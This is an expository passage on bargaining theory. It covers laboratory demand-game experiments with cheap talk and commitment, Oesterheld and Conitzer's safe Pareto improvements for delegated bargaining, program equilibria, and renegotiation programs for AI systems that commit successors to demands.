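Under the agreement, a binding demand also no longer forces the other player to concede. If player 1 commits a delegate to 6 under the new rules, player 2 can demand 5 or 6 and receive 5. Schelling's buyer could hold the price at $16,000 only because the seller would otherwise lose the sale. A player with a reliable commitment device, or a reputation for stubbornness, has the most to lose from making breakdown harmless and so has the best reason to refuse the agreement. An openly announced compromise improves the outcome of every clash and leaves compatible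 demands unaffected, but it is not safe because it changes the bargaining that comes before it.

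## Laboratory demand games with talk and binding contracts

The argument against announcing an even split assumed that players work out the new rules and care only about their own payoff, but real people may do neither. Experimental economists have paid volunteers to play the demand game and similar games, sometimes letting them talk or bind themselves first.

### Talking first and signing first

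Feltovich and Swierzbinski (2011) compared three versions of the demand game in *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*. In each, one player had an outside option, a payoff that player could take by walking away. In the basic version, the players just named their demands. In the second, they could first exchange cheap talk, messages that don't bind anyone or directly affect payoffs. In the third, they could also propose binding contracts, which the other player could accept or ignore.

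Talk raised efficiency, and binding contracts raised it further. Fewer players opted out, and fewer asked for less than they could have had.

Feltovich and Swierzbinski connect the two steps with two kinds of uncertainty, which they call "coordination-type" and "rationality-type". The ten-unit game roughly illustrates the difference. Two strangers may not know whether to aim for (5, 5), (6, 4) or (4, 6), and talk can settle that. But even after agreeing on (5, 5), each may doubt that the other will act sensibly. A binding contract removes this doubt. Without one, suppose a player thinks the other will demand 6 after all with probability q. Demanding 5 then brings 5(1 − q) on average, while demanding 4 brings a sure 4. If q is more than 1/5, demanding 4 is better, and a unit may go unclaimed even though the players had agreed to divide all ten.

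The fall in over-cautious demands matters because, in the fully mixed equilibrium of the ten-unit game, such demands waste more than clashes do. A contract that assigns all 10 units prevents both losses.

A contract of this kind is safe in the sense that both players preferred it, given their beliefs, when they accepted it, but the opportunity to sign contracts can still leave a player worse off. A player who would have demanded 5 in the basic game may now hold out for a contract that gives them 6, and the other player may accept because refusing looks worse. The second player then gets one unit less than if nobody had offered contracts.

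This possibility has some support, because the three versions also differed in the kinds of agreement players reached. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) conclude from the earlier experiment that the demand game's severe coordination problem leads to fewer agreements and pushes those that are reached towards equal splits. A player without an outside option can therefore do rather well in the basic game when bargaining succeeds. If talk and contracts help the stronger player exploit an advantage, the weaker one can lose even while the pair as a whole gains.

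### How far people hold to an even split

Anbarci and Feltovich ran their own experiment on unequal positions. Subjects earned their breakdown payoffs by doing a simple, repetitive task, so those in a strong position had worked for it. Some subjects then played the demand game, while others bargained freely, sending proposals back and forth until somebody accepted one or time ran out.

For both groups, the standard theories predict that each player gets their breakdown payoff plus half of what remains. With 10 units to divide and breakdown payoffs of 4 and 2, the predicted shares are 6 and 4. Raising a player's breakdown payoff by one unit should raise that player's share by half a unit and lower the other's by the same amount.

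About a quarter of the time, one player's breakdown payoff was more than half of the total. For example, if the breakdown payoffs are 6 and 1 out of 10, the predicted shares are 7.5 and 2.5. With an even split, the player whose breakdown payoff is 6 would get 5, which is 1 less than with no agreement.

Subjects in the demand game responded much less to their breakdown payoffs than theory predicts when neither player's breakdown payoff was above half. Free bargaining and a breakdown payoff above half each brought them closer to the prediction, but subjects exploited their position about as fully as predicted only when they had both. So the unequal equilibria of the demand game, which are troublesome in theory, seem to attract people less than one would expect, at least when half is acceptable to both sides.

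Players are drawn to exactly equal splits, not just to moderate demands. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues in which proposers chose between demanding 85 per cent of the money and one fixed alternative. Proposers made the larger demand less often when the alternative was exactly 50 per cent than when it was 45 or 55 per cent.

Some people will even give up money for an equal split. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, one bargainer could be sure of roughly 80 per cent of the total without any agreement, yet many pairs split the money equally. The pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a record sheet together, which probably made it awkward to insist on more. In 1985, Hoffman and Spitzer found that people exploited a strong position if they believed they had earned it and if the instructions made clear that exploiting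 it was acceptable, and that the instructions had the larger effect.

These results make (5, 5) a more plausible default for the ten-unit game than the theory alone would. But the default is also fragile, because if a line in the instructions can change how hard people bargain, introducing a formal contract could too.

### Hidden demands and stubborn opponents

A binding demand is useful only if the other side knows about it, as Schelling argued. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, varied the probability that a second player would learn the first player's demand. The first player knew only this probability when making the demand. A second player who learned the demand could accept or reject it, as in the ultimatum game. One who didn't had to name a demand too, as in the demand game. First players asked for less when the second player was less likely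 to learn their demand.

Such caution makes sense when the other player may not see the demand. In the ten-unit game, suppose the second player accepts whatever is left if they see the first player's demand, and demands 5 if they don't. The first player is then sure to get 5 by demanding 5. Demanding 6 gets them 6 if the demand is seen and nothing if it isn't, so it is better on average only if the chance of being seen is above 5/6.

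Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which some bargainers are obstinate and never lower their demands. An ordinary bargainer can gain by imitating them, because an opponent who can't tell the difference may give in. Embrey and colleagues introduced obstinate types into a series of bargaining experiments, and their subjects did imitate them. They also found evidence that some people instead opened with a demand low enough to accommodate an obstinate bargainer's demand.

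Both responses were in line with the theory, but subjects made aggressive demands more often and took longer to agree than it predicts. This is a bad sign for schemes that let only some players commit. A few players who can't back down give the others a reason to pretend that they can't either, and subjects in this experiment did so more than predicted. However, pretending helps only where bargaining continues after the first demands, so it gains nothing in the one-shot ten-unit game.

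### When both sides can bind themselves

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports the most direct recent test of two-sided commitment. In Jena, Germany, 288 students bargained in pairs over how to divide 12 euros in whole-euro amounts. If bargaining broke down, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and faced a new opponent every time.

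A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game. The proposer offered a division, and the responder, without seeing it, named the smallest share they would accept. Another third played a version in which the responder could first make a binding, visible commitment to refuse anything below a chosen amount. In the remaining sessions, both players made such commitments at the same time. If the two amounts added up to more than 12 euros, bargaining broke down. The commitment stage was therefore effectively a Nash demand game, except that an ultimatum game followed to divide anything the players had left unclaimed.

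A purely selfish responder who alone can commit should insist on 10 euros, leaving the proposer no better off than with no deal. No responder did this, and their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros across the two commitment versions. Proposers in the ultimatum game have almost the same incentives with the roles reversed, but they were much greedier. Seven of them made a total of 39 proposals to keep 10 euros or more.

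When both sides could commit, the proposer in theory had no reason to, because a proposer who waits can see the responder's commitment and claim the rest. Proposers committed anyway, mostly to demanding half. Responders asked for about a third of a euro less than when they alone could commit. By the later rounds, almost every commitment on either side was to 5 or 6 euros, and incompatible commitments had practically disappeared.

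By the end of the session, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely than in the ultimatum game when only responders could commit, and about 26 points more likely when both players could. Chlaß and Miettinen report that players earned nearly all the available money in the late rounds of both versions.

This looks very different from Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, in which players rush to demand everything. But it isn't a direct test of that model, because attempts to commit were free and always worked here, while in the model they are costly and may fail. The students also needed practice. With two-sided commitment, the chance of agreement rose by about 2 percentage points a round, and people in a serious dispute don't usually get sixteen rounds to learn against strangers who can't harm them.

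A taste for fairness can't be the whole explanation, since it should have restrained the proposers in the ultimatum game as well. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity fits better. A modest commitment leaves the other side with good options, and the other side responds in kind. They also find signs that people care about equal opportunities as well as equal payoffs.

A 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen discuss, is less encouraging. Responders chose both a minimum share and the cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the commitment credible. But responders behaved the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to, as though the risk of a clash didn't concern them.

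### Why a higher average is not a safe improvement

In the Jena experiment, commitment helped responders. In the last round, they earned an estimated average of about 3.60 euros in the ultimatum game and about 6 euros in either commitment version. Proposers averaged about 5.90 euros in the ultimatum game, and commitment made no statistically significant difference to their payoffs.

Large changes in both directions offset each other in the proposers' average. In the ultimatum game, proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, which left them 7.20 euros. If agreement was nearly certain in the commitment versions by the end, it must have been about 75 per cent likely in the ultimatum game. A proposer who always made the average offer and had it accepted three times in four would earn 0.75 × 7.20 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.90 euros, compared with 6 euros from an even split.

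So this typical proposer's average barely changes, but the even split raises the payoff from 2 euros to 6 in one encounter out of four and lowers it from 7.20 to 6 in the other three. These figures are only approximate, because the real offers varied and responders presumably turned down the low ones more often. They still show how a scheme can leave one side's average unchanged, or even raise it, while making most of that side's individual outcomes worse. An SPI can't do this, because it has to leave the proposer who would have got 7.20 with at least 7.20.

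Even the average depended on experience. According to the fitted trends, proposers in the first round earned about 0.70 euros less under two-sided commitment than in the ultimatum game, and they caught up only as the players learned to coordinate.

A laboratory comparison can sometimes prove that a scheme is not safe. If a scheme leaves every player at least as well off, the share of players who earn at least any given amount, such as 7 euros, can't fall. A fall too large to be due to chance therefore means that the scheme made somebody worse off. But the absence of a fall doesn't prove that a scheme is safe. Suppose half the pairs in the ten-unit game would have ended at (6, 4) and the other half at (4, 6), and a contract reverses the split in every pair. Every average and frequency stays the same, yet one player in each pair gets 2 units less.

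Money is also not quite the same as the payoff in the theory. Hoffman and Spitzer's subjects gave up money for an equal split, and presumably some of them were content to do so. A proposer in Jena who took 6 euros instead of 7.20 may have felt the same way.

The deeper difficulty is that each encounter happens only once, with or without the contract, so nobody observes what the same two people would have done in the other condition. Having the same people play both versions doesn't solve this, because they learn from the first and, by the second, may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Chlaß and Miettinen used separate groups partly for that reason.

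An experimenter could instead record each pair's demands once and work out what each player would earn under both sets of rules. This would show whether the new rules are safe for those demands, but not whether people who knew the rules would still make the same demands. The problem is less severe when the player is a program, since the experimenter can in principle run the same program from the same starting point under each set of rules.

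## Delegates told to treat a harmless clash as a war

An openly announced even split changes the bargaining because the people who choose the demands know that a clash won't hurt them. A player who bargains through a delegate can instead make the clash harmless while ensuring that the delegate still has the same reason to avoid it. Oesterheld and Conitzer build their theory of SPIs on this idea. Their main example is the territorial dispute mentioned earlier, between the imaginary countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia.

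### The desert dispute

Geologists have found oil in a nearly empty desert between the two countries, and both now want to annex it. Each country decides whether to demand the desert and whether to arm. An armed country that demands the desert sends an invasion force. An armed country that doesn't demand the desert gives it up but defends the territory it already has. An unarmed country that demands the desert sends only its leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer use these payoffs, with Aliceland's first in each cell.

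| | Bobbesia: demand, armed | Bobbesia: refrain, armed | Bobbesia: demand, unarmed | Bobbesia: refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries send invasion forces, they fight a devastating war and get −3 each. If both send only their leaders, their demands still conflict, but there is no war and each gets 1. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which then gets −5.

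Both of Aliceland's armed actions strictly dominate both of its unarmed ones. Against an armed Bobbesia, Aliceland gets at least −3 if it arms and −5 if it doesn't. Against an unarmed Bobbesia, it gets 5 if it arms and at most 2 otherwise. The same dominance holds for Bobbesia, so competent delegates with ordinary instructions will arm, which leaves the four cells in the top left corner. Those cells form a game of Chicken, which can end in war. Each country wants to demand the desert if the other refrains and to refrain if the other demands it.

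The two parliaments now forbid their delegates to arm, which leaves only the four cells in the bottom right corner. They also tell the delegates to value an unarmed clash at −3, as if it were a war. A parliament could do this by paying its delegate according to the following table.

| Delegates' payoffs | Bobbesia: demand, unarmed | Bobbesia: refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: demand, unarmed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
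| **Aliceland: refrain, unarmed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face exactly the same game as in the armed dispute, so whatever would have led them to demand or refrain there should lead them to do the same here. The countries' payoffs are also unchanged, except in a clash, where each country now gets 1 instead of −3.

Suppose the delegates would have played the symmetric equilibrium of the armed dispute, in which each demands the desert with probability 1/4. War would then break out one time in 16, and each country would expect a payoff of 0.75. The new instructions raise that expected payoff to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities, because the new instructions leave neither country worse off in any of the four cases.

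The false value of −3 is essential. Suppose the parliaments banned arms but left the delegates with the true payoffs. Demanding the desert would then yield 1 if the other delegate also demanded it and 2 if not, while refraining would yield 0 or 1. Both delegates would demand it, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert by default would get 1 instead of 2. The announced even split has the same defect.

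### The definition and its two assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer write Π(Γ) for the outcome that delegates reach when told to play the game Γ. A subset game Γˢ lets the delegates use some or all of the original actions and may assign them different payoffs. It is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u stands for the players' own payoffs in the original game and the inequality must hold for every player.

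Since the delegates will play only one of these games, the inequality has to rest on beliefs about how their behaviour in one game relates to their behaviour in another. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about this:

- Delegates never play a strictly dominated action, and removing one from the game doesn't change what they do.
- If two games contain no strictly dominated actions and are isomorphic, delegates play them in the same way.

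Two games are isomorphic if some renaming Φ of the actions turns one into the other, apart from the scale of the payoffs. Formally, for each player i there must be a positive number λᵢ and a constant cᵢ such that uᵢ(a) = λᵢu′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ for every outcome a. In the desert dispute, λ is 1 and c is 0 for both countries, because the copy uses the same payoffs.

An outcome correspondence maps each outcome of one game to the outcomes that might replace it in another. In the desert dispute, the first assumption links the full game to its armed part, and the second links the armed part to the unarmed copy. Together they link war to the harmless clash and every other armed outcome to its unarmed counterpart.

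Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if there is an outcome correspondence from Γ to Γˢ that never makes any player worse off. If such a correspondence exists, Γˢ is immediately an SPI. Conversely, if Γˢ is an SPI, linking each outcome of Γ to all the outcomes of Γˢ that are at least as good for everyone gives such a correspondence. The theorem mostly restates the definition in a form that is easier to check, so the case for any particular SPI depends on the two assumptions.

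To show that the assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate has a rulebook with one page for each type of game without dominated actions. Each page recommends an action. The delegate removes dominated actions from the game at hand, finds the page for the matching game and takes the recommended action. Such delegates satisfy both assumptions even if following their rulebooks regularly leads to war. An SPI therefore requires delegates to be consistent across games, but not to be good at avoiding conflict.

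### Searching for an SPI

To look for an SPI, one can first remove all the dominated actions, then assign each remaining action to an action of the original game, using no action twice, so that no outcome becomes worse for anyone. In the desert dispute, each country has two remaining actions and four original ones, which gives 12 possible assignments per country and 144 for the pair. Only two of the 144 leave neither country worse off. One changes nothing, and the other is the SPI just described.

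In larger games the search can take very long. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether the two assumptions yield a non-trivial SPI is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed SPI is therefore easy to verify, but no efficient method can find one in every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They show that a fast method for finding SPIs could also be used to decide quickly whether one network contains a copy of another, a problem known to be hard. The number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of actions that survive the first step, so the search is manageable when only a few survive.

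A small change to a game can also make Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions too weak to derive an SPI. Suppose Aliceland has a second way to invade, with the same payoffs as the first against an armed opponent and slightly different payoffs against an unarmed one. To derive an SPI for this version, they would also have to assume that removing a duplicate action makes no difference.

### When only one player can commit

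In the desert dispute, both parliaments have to change their instructions, but in some games one player can create an SPI alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with their Complicated Temptation Game.

Two players each deploy a robot. Each robot works on one of two projects, and the robots achieve more if they choose the same one. They also share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can choose whether to steal from it, and robot 2 can control access tightly or leave it free. With the payoffs in Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 draft, player 1 prefers that both robots work on project 2, while player 2 prefers project 1.

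| | Control, project 1 | Control, project 2 | Free, project 1 | Free, project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steal, project 1** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Steal, project 2** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Refrain, project 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Refrain, project 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for robot 1. Robot 2 can work this out, and it does better to control access if robot 1 steals. So by default the robots end up in the four cells at the top left, where the choice of project is still open.

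Player 1 can improve on this by forbidding robot 1 to steal. Robot 2 then gets nothing from tight control and at least 2 from free access, so it leaves access free. Player 1 also tells robot 1 to value the four remaining outcomes at 2, 1, 1 and 4, the values of the corresponding outcomes with theft and control. Robot 2's payoffs can stay as they are, because at 5, 2, 2 and 3 they are each 1 more than with theft and control. The new game is therefore isomorphic to the old one, so the robots should choose projects as they would have by default, and every outcome is better for both players by at least 1.

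If player 1 banned theft without changing robot 1's values, project 1 would give robot 1 a certain payoff of 3, while project 2 would give it either 2 or 5. Under the default, neither project guaranteed robot 1 a fixed payoff. The ban might therefore change which project the robots choose, and it could leave one of the players worse off.

If only one player can commit, that player might try for more. Player 1 could bind robot 1 to refrain and work on project 2. Robot 2's best reply is free access and project 2, which gives player 1 a payoff of 5. But player 2 then gets 3, when the default might have given 4. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is the better move if player 2 simply takes the best payoff still available. But they point out that people in ultimatum games often refuse unfair offers at their own expense. A player may retaliate because of an earlier commitment, out of anger,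 or to gain a reputation for resisting coercion. An SPI gives such a player no unfair terms to retaliate against.

### Programs that read each other

When an SPI needs both players to take part, each must make its part conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could arm and get 5. The instructions therefore have to refer to each other, which can create an infinite loop. If each delegate's program first runs the other program to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

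Computer scientists study this problem through program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then acts. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest design is the Prisoner's Dilemma instruction described earlier, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this design is fragile, because if one player adds a comment that doesn't change what the program does, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

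Some programs look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, so they can cooperate with programs written differently. Others simulate their opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains how these avoid simulating each other forever. Each program has a small probability of acting without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends. Previously studied programs of this kind could sustain far fewer equilibria than Tennenholtz's scheme.

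Tennenholtz's main result is a folk theorem, meaning a result that shows a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Any payoffs the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like, occur in some program equilibrium if each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, prove a similar result for two players without relying on programs. They construct a single game of conditional commitments whose equilibria include all feasible payoffs that give each player at least their minimax payoff. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends folk theorems of this type to players with private information.

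In the ten-unit game, these theorems add to the problem of choosing an equilibrium. A player can always get 4 by demanding 4, and an opponent who demands 6 can prevent the player from getting more. The minimax payoff is therefore 4. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues then covers every division from (4, 6) to (6, 4), as well as wasteful results such as (4, 4). The original game had seven equilibria, whereas conditional commitments can support infinitely many different payoffs. Bad equilibria also remain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still a program equilibrium, though no longer the only one.

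An SPI uses the same method without specifying a division. Each player's program checks whether the other player has submitted the same program and, if so, tells the delegate to play the replacement game as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any SPI can result from a program equilibrium, provided that the default gives each player at least the minimax payoff on average. In the proof, a player who submits a different program gets at most the minimax payoff. This is no more than the default gives on average, and the SPI gives at least as much as the default, so neither player gains by switching programs.

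Altering delegates' payoffs can also have the same effect as a conditional commitment. In 1990 the sociologist Werner Raub developed an idea of Amartya Sen's, in which each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma tells a delegate to prefer cooperating if and only if the other delegate cooperates. If both players do this, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but if only one does, both delegates still defect. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain that Raub takes the default, mutual defection, as known. They alter the delegates' payoffs for a different reason, to preserve a default that nobody can predict.

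### If the other side doesn't sign

The program also needs a clause for an opponent who hasn't submitted the same program. In the desert dispute, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the program demand the desert with the military in that case. The opponent's best reply is to arm and refrain, which yields 0, its minimax payoff in this game, so neither country can gain by trying to exploit the other's willingness to disarm.

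This clause protects a signer against exploitation, but it threatens non-signers. If Bobbesia's parliament gives its delegate ordinary instructions, the delegate now faces an invasion force and can get no more than 0, although the default might have given Bobbesia 1 or 2. If the delegate doesn't see the threat in time, or decides to resist it, there may be a war. War is certain if both countries sign but their programs differ in some trivial way, because each program then treats the other country as a non-signer. A single stray comment in one program could therefore raise the chance of war from one in 16 under the default to certainty.

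The milder alternative is for the delegate to play the original game as it would have by default. Similarly, in Kalai and colleagues' model, each player can always play the original game without a commitment. Suppose that each parliament either signs the SPI or gives ordinary instructions. If both sign and their texts match, they get the outcome of the SPI. Otherwise they get the default. Signing is then never worse than refusing, as long as a refusal doesn't affect how the delegates play the original game.

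The milder clause protects the signer less against an opponent who binds its delegate to invade. If the signer's delegate learns of this and gives in, the invader gets 2 and the signer gets 0. But a country could have used this tactic before anyone proposed an SPI, so signing creates no new weakness. If the signer's delegate instead acts as it would have by default, and the default is a Nash equilibrium, the opponent gains nothing from the tactic. In the symmetric equilibrium, an invader would get 0.75 on average, compared with 1 from signing.

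A player who mainly fears exploitation therefore has a reason to prefer the military clause, and one who mainly fears a mistake or a refusal has a reason to prefer the default clause. Only the default clause fits the idea of an improvement that leaves nobody worse off, because the military clause punishes a country for declining an offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention joint contracts that take effect only when everyone has signed. These work like the default clause and need no comparison of programs. With either clause, players who expect an SPI may change the default instructions they give their delegates, which is a separate problem.

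### No SPI with the existing demands

No demand in the ten-unit game is dominated, since each is the best reply to some opposing demand. All three demands therefore remain after the first step of the search. Each player's demands can be reassigned in six ways, giving 36 combinations for the pair.

The divisions (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4) are efficient, and each appears in only one cell of the table. An SPI has to leave each of them in place, since any other cell would be worse for somebody. Keeping (4, 6) in place fixes player 1's demand of 4 and player 2's demand of 6, and the other two divisions fix the remaining demands. So of the 36 reassignments, only the one that changes nothing passes the test.

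Banning the demand of 6 doesn't help either, because whoever would have received 6 by default is worse off, just as when the players ruled it out themselves. Restricting the delegates' actions and altering their payoffs therefore produces no SPI in the ten-unit game.

The scheme works in the desert because that game contains a second copy of the dispute in which a clash does no harm. The players can't use the scheme in the ten-unit game, because under its rules every clash destroys all 10 units.

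### Adding harmless actions

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider players who can create new actions for their delegates. These actions are tokens with no effect of their own. The delegates choose tokens and see each other's choices. The players must then carry out the outcome, or lottery over outcomes, that they have attached to that pair of tokens. The players separately specify how much each pair of tokens is worth to each delegate.

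For the ten-unit game, let the tokens be cards marked 4, 5 and 6. The players reward their delegates according to the original table, including 0 for a clash. If the cards are compatible, the players make the demands written on them. If not, both players demand 5.

| Players' payoffs | Delegate 2 picks 4 | Delegate 2 picks 5 | Delegate 2 picks 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate 1 picks 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
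| **Delegate 1 picks 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 (delegates: 0, 0) |
| **Delegate 1 picks 6** | 6, 4 | 5, 5 (delegates: 0, 0) | 5, 5 (delegates: 0, 0) |

The players' payoffs are the same as under the announced even split, but here the delegates still face a game equivalent to the original. By the isomorphism assumption, they make the same choices as before. If the default was (6, 4), player 1 still gets 6. If it was (6, 6), each player gets 5 instead of nothing.

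In the fully mixed equilibrium, resolving the clashes this way raises each player's expected payoff from 4 to about 4.47. The players can also recover the units left unclaimed when their delegates ask for too little. They can assign (5, 5) to a pair of 4s and a fair lottery between (4, 6) and (5, 5) to the cards 4 and 5, so that player 1 expects 4.5 and player 2 expects 5.5. With the mirror-image rule for 5 and 4, the players always divide all 10 units, and each has an expected payoff of 5.

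The divisions prescribed by this fuller version need no enforcement, because each is an equilibrium of the ten-unit game. Once the players know which division they are to carry out, neither can gain by making a different demand alone. The contracts with the delegates must be binding, however, because a player has no reason to penalise a delegate after a clash that did no harm.

Tokens also make it much easier to decide whether an SPI exists. The players only have to check whether the delegates might reach an inefficient outcome. If so, the players can replace that outcome with a better one and leave the rest alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a computer can decide this in polynomial time. But the players may disagree about which replacement to choose, since a clash could lead to (6, 4) just as well as to (5, 5).

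Even with tokens, SPIs can't achieve some gains. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the default could be (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, which gives each player 2 on average. Another outcome gives both players 3. Both would gain on average from a binding agreement on that outcome, but whoever would have received 4 would lose 1. No SPI can match this average gain.

The scheme also assumes that the extra step doesn't affect what the outcomes are worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention Chicken as a possible exception. Friends admire a driver who stays on course for taking a real risk, and wouldn't if everyone knew that a collision was impossible.

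### Would delegates play the copy like the original?

The isomorphism assumption rules out much of what helps people coordinate. Schelling argued that players often settle on an outcome that stands out because of its name or context, and these can differ between isomorphic games. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one could treat such context as part of the game, so games with different contexts would no longer count as the same. This answers the objection, but the assumption then applies to fewer games.

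The assumption also ignores the scale of the payoffs, which people take into account. Suppose player 1 multiplies all of one delegate's payoffs in the ten-unit game by 1.5. The new game is isomorphic to the old one, but the demands that give the players (4, 6) now give the delegates 6 each, while those that give the players (5, 5) give the delegates 7.5 and 5. Delegates drawn to equal payoffs, as Güth's subjects were, might choose (5, 5) in the old game and (4, 6) in the new one, which would lose player 1 a unit. The desert scheme avoids this particular danger because it copies the payoffs exactly.

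Even if the copy is exact, the delegates must care about their assigned payoffs and not the real ones. Suppose each delegate in the desert dispute gives weight w to its country's true payoff and weight 1 − w to the assigned payoff. The delegate then values an unarmed clash at −3 + 4w. If w is below 3/4, each delegate demands the desert with probability 1/(4 − 4w) in the symmetric equilibrium, which is 1/4 when w is 0 and 1/2 when w is 1/2. If w is above 3/4, the delegate always demands the desert. A patriotic delegate would therefore bargain harder in the copy, and the other country could get 1 instead of 2.

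This makes the assumption doubtful for human delegates, who know what is at stake and may care about it. It is more plausible for a program that acts only on the payoff table it receives, because the program can't tell whether a clash is really a war.

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the assumption about dominated actions, too, can fail if the delegates can make further commitments or will play the game repeatedly. An unarmed delegate might then be following a sensible long-term strategy, and removing the unarmed actions could change what the delegates do.

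### Choosing between games

The 2025 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer extends the method from delegates' instructions to any choice between games. The person choosing for the players may know only how the outcomes of some of these games correspond. In one example, two versions of Chicken are isomorphic once a dominated action is removed from the first. Each outcome of the second version is better for both players than the corresponding outcome of the first, so the second is the safe choice even if nobody can predict how either will end.

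Such conclusions can be limited, as the ten-unit game shows. Suppose an outsider with 2 spare units wants to help the players. Giving each player 1 unit whatever happens produces an isomorphic game, so both are better off under the isomorphism assumption. The assumptions don't guarantee that both benefit if each player gets the unit only after a clash, because that game is not isomorphic to the original, even though the gift seems better targeted.

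Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete if the assumptions about corresponding outcomes can take any form. A single counterexample can refute a claimed improvement, but confirming it may require ruling out a vast number of ways people might play all the games on the list. Simple rules, such as chaining two correspondences or combining two that relate the same pair of games, can miss conclusions that follow from the assumptions.

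For more natural assumptions, such as those about dominated actions and isomorphic games, the simple rules yield every conclusion that follows and work in polynomial time. Another natural assumption concerns games in which two players can both take a risky action for a high reward or both play safe for a lower one. Under this assumption, players who would have chosen the risky action should still choose it if the payoffs change only in ways that make it more attractive.

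This is consistent with the earlier NP-completeness result, because the efficient method compares games on a given list, whereas players designing instructions for their delegates have to search an enormous number of possible games. The 2025 paper also strengthens the earlier result, which covered only SPIs that certain rules of inference could derive. The result now covers every SPI of this type that follows from the two assumptions by any argument.

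## Renegotiating after incompatible demands

Tokens can make every clash harmless, but each player still has to decide beforehand whether to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues study that decision. In their model, each player assigns a probability to every program the other side might submit, then submits the program with the highest expected payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer's players, by contrast, assign no probabilities to what their delegates will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who choose alone, each relying on their own beliefs, will choose programs that produce an SPI.

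*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a clash much like the demands of (6, 6) in the ten-unit game. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource. Because it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may do this before either finds out. A promise to withdraw the demand after a clash might not help, because an opponent who could see the promise would have a reason to demand more. Renegotiation is a narrower promise. The players let their demands stand and replace the result only if it is inefficient, with one that both have agreed to accept.

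### How sensible beliefs lead to a clash

The main example is the Scheduling Game described earlier, in which the players choose a meeting time. Slots 1, 2 and 3 give the players payoffs of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and a failure to meet gives both 0.

Player 2 might submit a program that names slot 1 if the other program's text is exactly "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. This is reasonable because it brings player 2 a payoff of 3 against an opponent who names slot 2, and still brings 1 against "always slot 1". Suppose player 1 assigns probability q to this program and 1 − q to "always slot 2". Submitting "always slot 1" then brings player 1 an average of 3q. Submitting anything else brings at most 1, because either program would name slot 2 in response. Player 1 should therefore submit "always slot 1" if q is more than 1/3.

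If player 2 reasons in the same way, the programs clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, meaning that each program is best given its owner's beliefs, which may be wrong. This is a much weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, but their results are stronger than this might imply because they hold for all beliefs that meet certain conditions.

### The renegotiation program

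A renegotiation program has two parts. One is a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted. The other is a renegotiation function, a list that assigns to every outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players, and that improves at least one outcome for somebody. The program then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other player's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs the default program against it and stops.
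2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It looks up the replacement for that outcome in both players' renegotiation functions.
4. If the two replacements are the same, it plays its own part of the replacement.
5. If they differ, it plays its own part of the default outcome.

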